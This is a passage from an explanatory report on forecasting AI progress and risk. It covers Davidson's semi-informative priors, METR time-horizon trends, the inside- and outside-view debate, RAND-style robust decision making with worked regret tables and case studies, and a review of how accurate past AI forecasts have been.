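Davidson corrects this by keeping Laplace's one imaginary success and adding more imaginary failures. With b imaginary failures, the chance of success on the first trial is f = 1/(1 + b), so b = 1/f − 1. The chance of failing m more times after n real failures is

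(b + n)/(b + n + 1) × (b + n + 1)/(b + n + 2) × … × (b + n + m − 1)/(b + n + m).

Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (b + n)/(b + n + m). The chance of success within m more trials is therefore m/(b + n + m).

By 2026, researchers had been trying for 70 years. If f = 1/300, then b = 299 and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. If f = 1/50, the chance is 10/129, or 7.8%.

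| First-trial probability f | Chance of AGI in the first ten years of research | Chance in the next ten years, after 70 failed years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 17% | 7.8% |
| 1/300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/3000 | 0.33% | 0.32% |

When the first-trial probability f is small, the 70 years of failure barely change the forecast. At Davidson's central value of 1/300, they lower the ten-year chance of AGI only from 3.2% to 2.6%. The failures rule out high estimates in this model, since no value of f gives a ten-year chance above 10/80, or 12.5%. But a low estimate has to come mostly from the initial guess. To arrive at 0.3%, someone must start with an f of 1/3000, which implies even odds of success only after 2,999 years.

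The other big choice is what counts as a trial. Counting months instead of years changes nothing if the forecaster also multiplies b by 12. But a trial could instead be a 1% increase in the total research effort so far, or in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. Both have grown fast. Papers on AI were increasing by about 11% a year when Davidson wrote, while the number of researchers in American research and development as a whole had grown by about 4% a year. A decade of rapid growth contains more trials, which raises the chance of success. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted research effort and 15% when he counted computing power, though part of the increase from 8% to 15% came from starting the count later.

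One commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, which explains the method, calls the method useless because AI research has no clear "first trial" with a sensible probability of success. Davidson tested a version of this objection by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. Compared with his simpler model, this one gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but the two were within a factor of two of each other after a few decades, because nobody knew how many steps were left.

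A more serious limitation is that the method leaves out what AI can already do, which anyone who has used a recent model knows something about. For such a person, the method provides a starting point, and the rest of the forecast has to come from evidence about how fast AI is improving.

### Extending a trend

Much of that evidence consists of trends in computing power and in what AI can do. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues tested 11 leading models from 2019 to 2025 and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months. They projected that it would reach one month of working time between mid-2028 and mid-2030 (an 80% range), if the trend continued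 and results on test tasks carried over to real work.

A forecaster can extrapolate the length of tasks AI can complete without comparing AI to electricity or anything else, but needs a reason to expect the trend to continue. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a possible mechanism. If a task has n steps and a model gets each one wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The model has a 50% chance of success when n is about 0.69/ε, which is about 69 steps at a 1% error rate and about twice as many at half that rate. Error rates tend to fall by a fixed proportion each time computing power doubles, so as long as computing power grows exponentially, the length of tasks should too. But real steps aren't independent. A model can sometimes go back and fix a mistake, and a misunderstanding at the start can ruin everything that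 follows.

If growth in computing power drives the trend, the trend should slow when that growth slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that better algorithms also depend on computing power, because researchers need it for experiments. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They checked part of this on two families of AI models whose members differ in size but share a training method. Plotted against computing power on logarithmic scales, time horizon followed a nearly straight line that levelled off a little at the top. They don't consider the test decisive.

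They then used OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. This moved their forecast for AI that completes month-long tasks 50% of the time from 2029 to 2033, and delayed their forecast for an 80% success rate by seven years.

Their model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research without more computing power, which would break the trend in the other direction. In *The Weak Inside View*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made a similar argument about Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He argued that human thought had driven the doubling, so minds running a million times faster should speed it up. A commenter replied that computers already helped design chips, and engineers needed more of this help with every generation just to keep up the pace. Knowing the cause of a trend shows where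 it might break, but people can still disagree about whether it would speed up or slow down.

Experience with other technologies gives another reason to trust trends. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used past cost data for 53 technologies to make forecasts, basing each one only on data from before the period it covered. In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks add up. If K is the size of a typical shock and there are T years of past data, the variance of the forecast error τ years ahead is K²(τ + τ²/T). The first term comes from future shocks, and the second from error in estimating the steady amount. With six years of data, a typical error of a factor of 1.5 one year ahead grows to a factor of about 3 after five years and 7 after ten.

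Farmer and Lafond found sudden changes of trend in their data, but these weren't large or frequent enough to make forecasting useless. This argument still relies on a reference class of trends. The 53 trends also track cost, and it isn't clear that a trend in ability will behave the same way.

Even a reliable trend can be extended in several ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's updated doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023. Going from one-hour tasks to month-long ones takes about 7.4 doublings, which means four years at the slower rate and 2.7 at the faster one. The shape of the curve is uncertain too. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of tasks that models complete without written reasoning, found that an exponential curve fitted only slightly better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The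 longest available tasks take people about 30 hours, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), and extending the measure beyond that seems difficult.

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser describes a trend that did break. For decades, chips got faster at carrying out instructions one after another. This stopped in 2004 because engineers couldn't reduce the energy per calculation fast enough to keep the chips from overheating. A researcher who looked into it for Muehlhauser found that the industry had warned in its roadmaps of obstacles with no known solution, and had dated them fairly accurately. But until 2007, the same roadmaps still included speed targets that were far too high. The engineers understood what might stop the trend but didn't predict that it would stop.

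### The quarrel over the outside view

Forecasters who ignore a project's details and look at how similar projects turned out are often said to take the "outside view", while those who start from the details take the "inside view". In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they usually finished one day before, so they would have made a better forecast by ignoring their plans and relying on their past experience.

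It is much less clear that this lesson applies to AI. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to an internet mailing list, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive, because no past cases are similar enough. He said that people who choose a reference class after thinking about the question will choose one that gives the answer they want. Hanson (2005) replied under the same title, suggesting the class of events that someone had predicted and described as unlike anything before. A researcher could count how many happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why this class was any better than the class of predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson thought that even a crude outside view would usually beat the inside view, because simple statistical models so often beat experts' intuition.

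Yudkowsky described three people who each took an outside view of rapidly self-improving AI in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One compared it to prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it to past jumps in economic growth and projected another one. Yudkowsky himself would compare it to the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, which suggests that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will be badly wrong. Whatever happens, one of the three will be able to say afterwards that it was similar to their examples. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept that this yields only vague predictions.

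Hanson replied in the comments that he had written a great deal about AI beyond that one projection and had never tried to end the discussion. He also suggested choosing between reference classes by preferring categories that many people had already found useful on related problems. That is better than choosing freely, but it favours familiar categories, and the dispute is about whether AI will be unfamiliar.

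People who worry about AI are on both sides of this dispute. Yudkowsky, who worries a great deal, wrote in 2005 that anyone who tried to put a number on AI's arrival date was bound to fail. On that point he was closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than to most people who share his fears.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the term "outside view" was causing trouble. He listed things that people call an outside view, including trend extrapolation, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias and feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The experiments support using reference classes, he argued, but people cite that support for what are really hunches. He wanted forecasters to say exactly which method they were using. Some readers found this too strict. One defended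 the distinction between inside and outside views because it separates arguments based on patterns, such as a growth curve, from arguments about mechanisms, such as what a training method can teach a model. That distinction is useful, but it doesn't show which kind of argument to trust. If forecasters follow Kokotajlo's advice, a critic at least knows what evidence to ask for.

### Using several classes

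Muehlhauser suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and combining several. The superforecaster David Manheim agrees in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020). His example is how long Kim Jong Un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68, while Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators of small nuclear powers would be a more relevant class, but hardly any exist. Each class reflects a different idea of what is likely to kill him, so a forecaster who uses only one assumes that the other ideas don't matter.

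Averaging the forecasts from different reference classes also gives a better Brier score, on average, than picking one of them at random. Suppose one class gives a probability of 5% and another gives 45%, for an average of 25%. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 0.90 and 0.30, an average of 0.60, while the combined forecast scores 0.56 (lower is better). If it doesn't happen, they score 0.00 and 0.20, an average of 0.10, while the combined forecast scores 0.06. The combined forecast can't beat the better of the two, but nobody knows in advance which one that is.

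Davidson's central estimate of 8% is a mixture of this kind. He gave initial weights of 30% to counting years, 30% to counting research effort, 30% to counting computing power, and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He set those weights by intuition, which is one reason his range is so wide.

Nobody has a good general rule for choosing weights. One reader of Manheim's post offered $100 to anyone who could find one by the end of the following year. Manheim thinks a forecaster should first work out what drives the outcome, rather than focus on weights. In forecasting tournaments, he predicted share prices from option prices, which reflect how much traders expect a share to move. He scored much better than superforecasters who had built their own models from past prices. No market is nearly as informative about AI.

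For very small probabilities, even the choice of average matters. Freitas-Groff's lowest and highest figures for extinction by 2070 were 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Their ordinary average is about 8%, almost all of it from the higher figure. Their geometric mean, which gives equal weight to each figure's order of magnitude, is about 0.4%. Two people could therefore accept the same classes, weight them equally and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

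## The case for choosing policies that do well across many futures

A government doesn't have to decide whether the chance of extinction by AI is nearer 0.4% or 8% if it can find a policy that is good enough in either case. Some researchers therefore want to spend less effort on forecasts and more on testing policies against many possible futures. They developed their methods on problems such as water supply, where long-range forecasts are also poor.

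### Starting from the policy

Governments usually ask for a forecast, then look for the best policy for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act" and argues that it works well when forecasts are accurate and undisputed. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast and never decide, or trust it and choose a policy that fails when events turn out differently. Opponents of a policy can also attack the forecast behind it, even if the policy would make sense without one. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that prediction-based methods can often undermine trust.

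Lempert and his colleagues at RAND start from a policy, often the one already in force, and look for futures in which it would fail. They then ask what someone would have to believe about the future to prefer a different policy. People who disagree about probabilities can work on that question together. There is some sign that this could help with AI, since the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both ranked AI first for extra funding despite their different estimates.

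### Robust decision making step by step

The people with a stake in the decision first agree on their goals, the options, and the uncertain facts that could change the result. They also need a model, usually a computer program, that calculates how each option would perform under given assumptions.

The government in the earlier example can spend $2 billion on retraining to prevent a $10 billion loss if AI displaces office workers. It wants to keep the total cost low, but it doesn't know whether displacement will come or how fast. It could do nothing, start the scheme now, or spend $0.3 billion on preparations and start the scheme only when job losses reach an agreed level. Suppose that under the third option, the damage before the scheme takes effect is $1 billion if displacement is slow and $6 billion if it is fast.

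Analysts next test every option in many futures, each a different combination of assumptions. They don't need to say how likely each future is. A real study uses hundreds or thousands of futures, but three are enough here. In each future, they compare the option with a fixed standard, such as a budget, or calculate its regret. If displacement is fast, the waiting plan costs $8.3 billion (0.3 + 2 + 6). Starting now would have cost $2 billion, so the regret is $6.3 billion.

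| Plan | Regret if no displacement comes | Regret if displacement is slow | Regret if displacement is fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $8 billion | $8 billion |
| Start the scheme now | $2 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare, then start when job losses reach the agreed level | $0.3 billion | $1.3 billion | $6.3 billion |

If the government can accept a regret of up to $1.5 billion, the waiting plan fails only when displacement is fast. A small table makes this easy to see, but a real model may have dozens of uncertain inputs, so analysts use a search algorithm to find what the failures have in common. One widely used algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly cuts away a thin slice in which the plan mostly succeeded, until most of what remains is failures. The result might be that the plan tends to fail when losses exceed $6 billion and more than a third of them come in the first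 year.

Analysts can check such a description by calculating what share of the failures it captures and what share of the futures it fits are failures. If a plan fails in 300 of 1,000 futures, and the description fits 280 futures, of which 240 are failures, those shares are 80% (240/300) and 86% (240/280). Adding more conditions might make the description more accurate, but would make it harder for decision-makers to use.

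Once they know what makes the plan fail, they try to repair it and run the model again. For example, the government might pass the necessary law in advance so that retraining can start within weeks. Suppose this adds $0.2 billion to the cost of preparing, but cuts the early damage to $0.2 billion if displacement is slow and $0.9 billion if it is fast. The plan's regret is then $0.5 billion without displacement, $0.7 billion with slow displacement and $1.4 billion with fast displacement. The plan is now robust because it is acceptable in all three futures, even though it isn't the best option in any of them.

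Robust decision making leaves open which rule to use for the final choice. Analysts often favour the plan that is acceptable in the most futures, and sometimes the one with the smallest maximum regret. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020), a philosophical assessment of the approach, discusses it as a norm of "robust satisficing", where satisficing means settling for an option that is good enough.

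### Plans that change course

The waiting plan is an adaptive plan. Such a plan sets out what to do now, which signs to watch, and what to do if one appears. The sign that prompts a change is called the trigger. In the waiting plan, the trigger is a certain level of job losses.

RAND developed an early form of this approach for the US Army at the end of the Cold War. Planners go through a written plan and mark the assumptions that would ruin it if they were wrong. They then look for ways to make the weakest assumptions more likely to hold, prepare a response in case they don't, and choose warning signs to watch for that would show they are failing.

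A government that lets companies publish model weights may be assuming that published models won't help an amateur make a pathogen. It could make that assumption more likely to hold by requiring DNA suppliers to screen their orders. It could also draft a ban on publication in advance, test each new model for dangerous skills, and impose the ban if a model exceeds an agreed level. The test would have to come before publication, because publication can't be undone. Adaptive planning works best when a government can reverse its first step or notice trouble early.

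A badly chosen trigger can itself do harm. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. The measurements also need continued funding, or the plan becomes an occasional review that gives no early warning.

### A water plan for southern California

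The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing region of southern California. In 2005 it adopted a 25-year plan to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%. The plan did not account for climate change, so in 2007 RAND helped the agency test it.

Lempert and colleagues report that RAND tested the plan against 200 futures, which differed in the climate, the price of imported water, the spread of water-saving technology and how well the agency met its targets. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. RAND chose the futures to cover a wide range of assumptions and didn't estimate how likely each one was, so this result doesn't mean the plan had a 60% chance of failing.

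In the analysis, three of six uncertain factors explained the failures, and only in combination: rainfall at least 10% lower, a drop of at least 3% in the share of rain that reaches the aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than planners expected. The agency could do well enough in a drier climate unless the other two conditions also occurred.

RAND then compared ways to fix the plan. In one version, the agency kept the same first steps but checked supply against demand every five years and acted if the gap exceeded a set limit.

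| Plan | Futures with excessive costs, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| 2005 plan as written | about 120 |
| 2005 plan with checks every five years | about 30 |
| The same, with more recycling and more storage of surplus water for dry years | 25 |

The agency chose the last of these. It could have removed almost all the failures by immediately making every improvement RAND considered, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out. RAND had no good cost data for the improvements, so it could only rank the plans by difficulty.

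The number of futures in which plans failed fell by 95, and regular checks account for about 90 of that reduction. This is strong support for adaptive planning within this model. However, the simulated agency always acts when the gap exceeds the limit, whereas a real agency might have a new board by then, or no money. The results also come from a simulation, and the method's developers accept that the method needs much more evaluation in practice.

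Another RAND study shows how a single hidden assumption can decide a result. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing the programme in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that without the programme, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied that payment from nothing to all uninsured losses, and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors.

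The two factors that mattered most were how much Congress would pay and how likely an attack was to cause more than $40 billion in losses. The programme saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of both, and almost any payment other than zero would have reversed the official conclusion. Congress renewed the programme. RAND still used forecasts, taking a risk company's estimates of attacks as its starting point, but it could show how wrong those estimates would have to be to change the answer.

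### Proposals for AI

Governments and other organisations already test AI policies against more than one future, though usually only a few. Officials across the UK government have used a set of written scenarios from 2023 to test policies, and the Government Office for Science has updated that set in *AI Scenarios 2030*. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 meeting in Washington of 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international bodies. They worked back from two very different futures to identify steps worth taking in either.

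In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments prepare for early AGI without first agreeing on how likely it is, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. They still think forecasts are useful, and that trends in computing power and investment help to predict what is coming. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should give priority to measures that avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes.

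A handful of scenarios can leave out what actually happens. In 2026, a writer on the forum LessWrong compared relying on them to preparing for a game of Othello by working out the most likely sequence of moves, which is useless after the first unexpected move. The writer thought it better to choose a general strategy, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, and test it on billions of simulated games to find where it does badly. The writer proposed testing AI governance strategies in the same way, with software that generates tens of thousands of futures. These might differ, for example, in whether China blockades Taiwan and whether the island's chip factories survive. Think tanks could adapt the software themselves or hire consultants to do it, and would then know in advance when to change their plans.

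Simulating AI governance is harder than simulating Othello. A simulated game of Othello is as good as a real one because the rules are known. A simulation of AI governance needs rules for how companies, governments and AI systems behave, and nobody knows what those are. The writer also worried that if many think tanks used the same model, they would all make the same mistakes.

*Rebooting AI Governance*, an earlier essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes what such a model might contain. Simulated AI developers, regulators and members of the public would each follow their own rules and react to one another. The uncertain inputs would include how much computing power AGI needs, how many secret AGI projects exist and how willing the public is to resist. The policy options would include audits, licences, monitoring of the chip supply chain and funding for safety research. An algorithm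 would search for combinations of policies that couldn't do better on one goal without doing worse on another, then test them on tens of thousands of futures. The essay describes its examples as very rough. Unlike a project to map the arguments about AI risk, which planned to calculate the probability of a given catastrophe, this method is meant to find policies that don't depend on such a number.

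### A finished study of automation

RAND published a full study of one part of AI governance a year before the LessWrong post, whose writer knew of nobody doing this kind of work in the field. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, tested 81 combinations of policies that encourage or discourage automation. He ran them through thousands of futures that differed in how fast automation spreads, how much it raises productivity and how far different tasks depend on one another. He measured growth, inequality, regret and the share of futures in which each combination met its goals.

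His model has two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation replaces people in tasks they do now, while vertical automation improves processes that machines already carry out. All the best policy combinations included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the goal. The right policy on horizontal automation depended mainly on how hard new tasks are to automate and how quickly automation spreads without help.

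In Sytsma's model, a government could encourage vertical automation without a forecast, but would need to know more before deciding how far to encourage horizontal automation. This result is more useful than a single "robust" package would have been. It is also hard to apply, because Sytsma notes that researchers still need better ways to tell the two kinds apart in a firm or an industry. A company that installs an AI system may use it both to improve its software and to replace staff.

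Sytsma's study is about growth and inequality, so it can't show whether these methods would work for catastrophic risks. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) observes that people design AI governance rules without systematically simulating how companies and users will adapt to them.

### Whether anyone can model the effects of AI

People at RAND argued about the value of imperfect models long before it worked on AI. In April 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British task force began the two-month voyage there. Everyone knew which forces would fight, and people at RAND who distrusted its combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

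Steven Bankes, a RAND researcher, later answered them by separating two uses of a model. Some models combine what is known about a system and, once tested, can be used in place of it. Analysts use others only to explore what follows from different assumptions, which can teach them something even when they can't tell which assumptions are true. A simulation of the Falklands war might have shown which mix of ships could cope with many kinds of attack, without predicting which attack would come. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) makes the same case for AI governance, arguing that simulations are likely to reveal unintended consequences that rule-makers have missed.

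This answer is convincing when people know how the main parts of a system are connected but not the exact numbers. They know that less rain means less groundwater, even if they don't know how much less. But varying the numbers in a model can't make up for a missing connection, and with AI, people also disagree about the connections. They don't know, for example, whether AI that automates research would keep speeding up its own progress, or whether methods for controlling today's models would work on much stronger ones.

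In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they were slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they were nearly perfect. In one pair of scenarios, cars introduced in 2020, when they were 10% safer than the average driver, saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. Cars introduced in 2040, when they were nearly perfect, saved 580,000. Kalra and Groves modeled 500 futures, and early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all of them.

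It would be hard to find a more robust result. Yet Kalra thought the right policy probably lay between the two, because a crash could turn the public against self-driving cars and stop the industry, with possibly the greatest loss of life of all. The calculations didn't capture that danger, and adding more futures of the same kind wouldn't have revealed it. (Kalra's spouse was co-founder of a self-driving vehicle company, which RAND disclosed, adding that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the research.)

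Analysts can depend less on any one model by using several. A climate study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026), combined rival versions of the parts of climate-economy models and calculated each policy's regret if another combination turned out to be right. The most robust policy cut emissions faster. But *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of such models, reports that none of the methods for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique answer. Researchers on AI and society also have far fewer models to compare than climate researchers, who have spent decades building them.

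Language models may help fill the gap. Older simulations needed a fixed rule for each person or company, but a language model can play an official who reads a new law and decides what to do. According to *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), this makes it possible to simulate policy areas that formal models couldn't reach. The paper also warns that the way people interact with these simulations doesn't encourage them to explore many assumptions, although they can. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses generative AI to rewrite and evaluate many written scenarios. These methods make it much easier to generate possible futures, but they don't show that the simulated people behave as real ones would, so the advice in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* to treat results as hypotheses seems right.

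### Which futures to include

A plan can look robust because the analysts left out the futures in which it fails, or hopeless because they included absurd ones. A reader commenting on *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, an essay that introduces these methods, objected that the choice of scenarios is arbitrary. The author accepted the objection as justified, but replied that researchers have methods for selecting relevant scenarios and can combine them with judgement.

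David Robalino and Robert Lempert used this approach in an early study of whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for clean technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, which they limited to ranges found in earlier research. They kept only futures that reproduced 50 years of economic growth and energy use, and in which new technologies spread no faster than the fastest on record. That left 1,611 futures, whose mid-century emissions differed by up to a factor of ten. The combined policy did better than a tax alone unless climate damage was small or new technologies spread easily without help. They then used an algorithm to search for futures that would contradict this conclusion, and found none.

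Limits like these are harder to justify for AI. A rule that nothing may change faster than it ever has would exclude the explosive growth that some forecasters expect, which is most of what the two sides disagree about. Without such a rule, the analysts have to decide how extreme a future to include, which arguably reintroduces forecasting. They can at least publish the limits they chose, so that a critic can change them and rerun the analysis.

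### When good enough is not good enough

A policy that is acceptable in most futures may still be disastrous in a few. Suppose one AI policy is acceptable in 990 of 1,000 futures but leads to extinction in the other ten. A second is acceptable in only 900 but leads to nothing worse than a recession in the other hundred. An analyst who only counted acceptable futures would choose the first policy. Analysts can avoid this by measuring how badly a policy fails, or by rejecting any policy that allows extinction in a future they take seriously. But if they look only at the worst case, one far-fetched future can determine which policy they choose. The review of climate-economy models finds that choosing the policy with the best worst case is often too conservative.

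Whether a policy does well across many futures also depends on which outcomes people consider acceptable, and they can't determine that by simulation. In Sytsma's study, several policies achieved moderate growth in many futures, but growth large enough to change which countries lead the world economy required specific policies and technological conditions. A government that wants only moderate improvement may therefore find a robust policy, while a more ambitious one has to choose a policy that works only if the technology develops in a certain way.

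Adaptive plans can avoid part of this problem, since a government can start with a cautious policy and replace it when a warning sign appears. These plans need enough time between the sign and the harm to change the policy. Sarma and colleagues point out that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026. If those forecasters are right, annual reviews will be too slow, and much of the preparation may come too late. The LessWrong writer also notes that companies and governments have reasons to keep important developments secret, so a sign may become visible only when it is already time to act.

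Mengesha proposes debating responses to AI emergencies in advance, to save time when one occurs. A public authority would keep a register of possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what they would do in each one, what would trigger that response and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicting plans. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Mengesha expects resistance because companies value the freedom to decide later, which published triggers would limit.

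## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Enough AI forecasts have now reached their target dates to test some of each side's claims about them. Most of these forecasts are about what AI can do, fewer are about its effects on society, and none can show how likely a catastrophe is.

### The milestones of the 2022 tournament

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* singles out four about AI. Three were about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

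| Milestone | Probability superforecasters gave to what happened | Probability experts gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, but the experts were less wrong on all four questions. The questions aren't independent, because better language models raised all the scores, so anyone who misjudged those models was wrong on all four. The table is therefore closer to one piece of evidence in the experts' favour than to four. Multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent would make the actual results about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', which overstates the evidence for the experts.

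The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. So their mistake about AI didn't come from a general habit of underrating new technology.

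Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

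### Forecasts made closer to the event

Since 2025, the institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters for new forecasts. Some of these have gone out of date almost immediately, even though they looked only a few months ahead rather than three years.

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One commenter pointed out that this was five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The forecast was still badly off, but on a test this small,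 two extra problems raise the score by about 13 percentage points.

The panel's next wrong forecast is harder to blame on a small test. In April 2026, the best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours, meaning that it could complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert expected the longest time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey had closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

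AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. That is consistent with the median forecast, but few of the experts probably expected it within about a year. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. He calls this "woefully off" in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

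A group of enthusiasts did much better in an online survey that opened in late 2024, in which 421 people forecast AI's progress in 2025. Most of those with experience in AI had worked in it for five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their results on benchmarks related to AI research.

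| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

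Two of these forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. They contrast most with the expert panel's forecasts on FrontierMath. In August 2025, Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The enthusiasts had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025. By September 2026, the score was 94%.

In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse than those who expected them later, although the difference could be chance. The enthusiasts probably did well because they followed the benchmarks closely rather than because they expected AGI soon.

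### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes AI's next few years almost month by month. In it, companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence during 2027. Unlike most scenarios, it contains many numbers that people can check.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted, so a year's predicted progress would take about 18 months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, or about 16 months.

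The average covers large differences. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, on the other hand, reached $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.)

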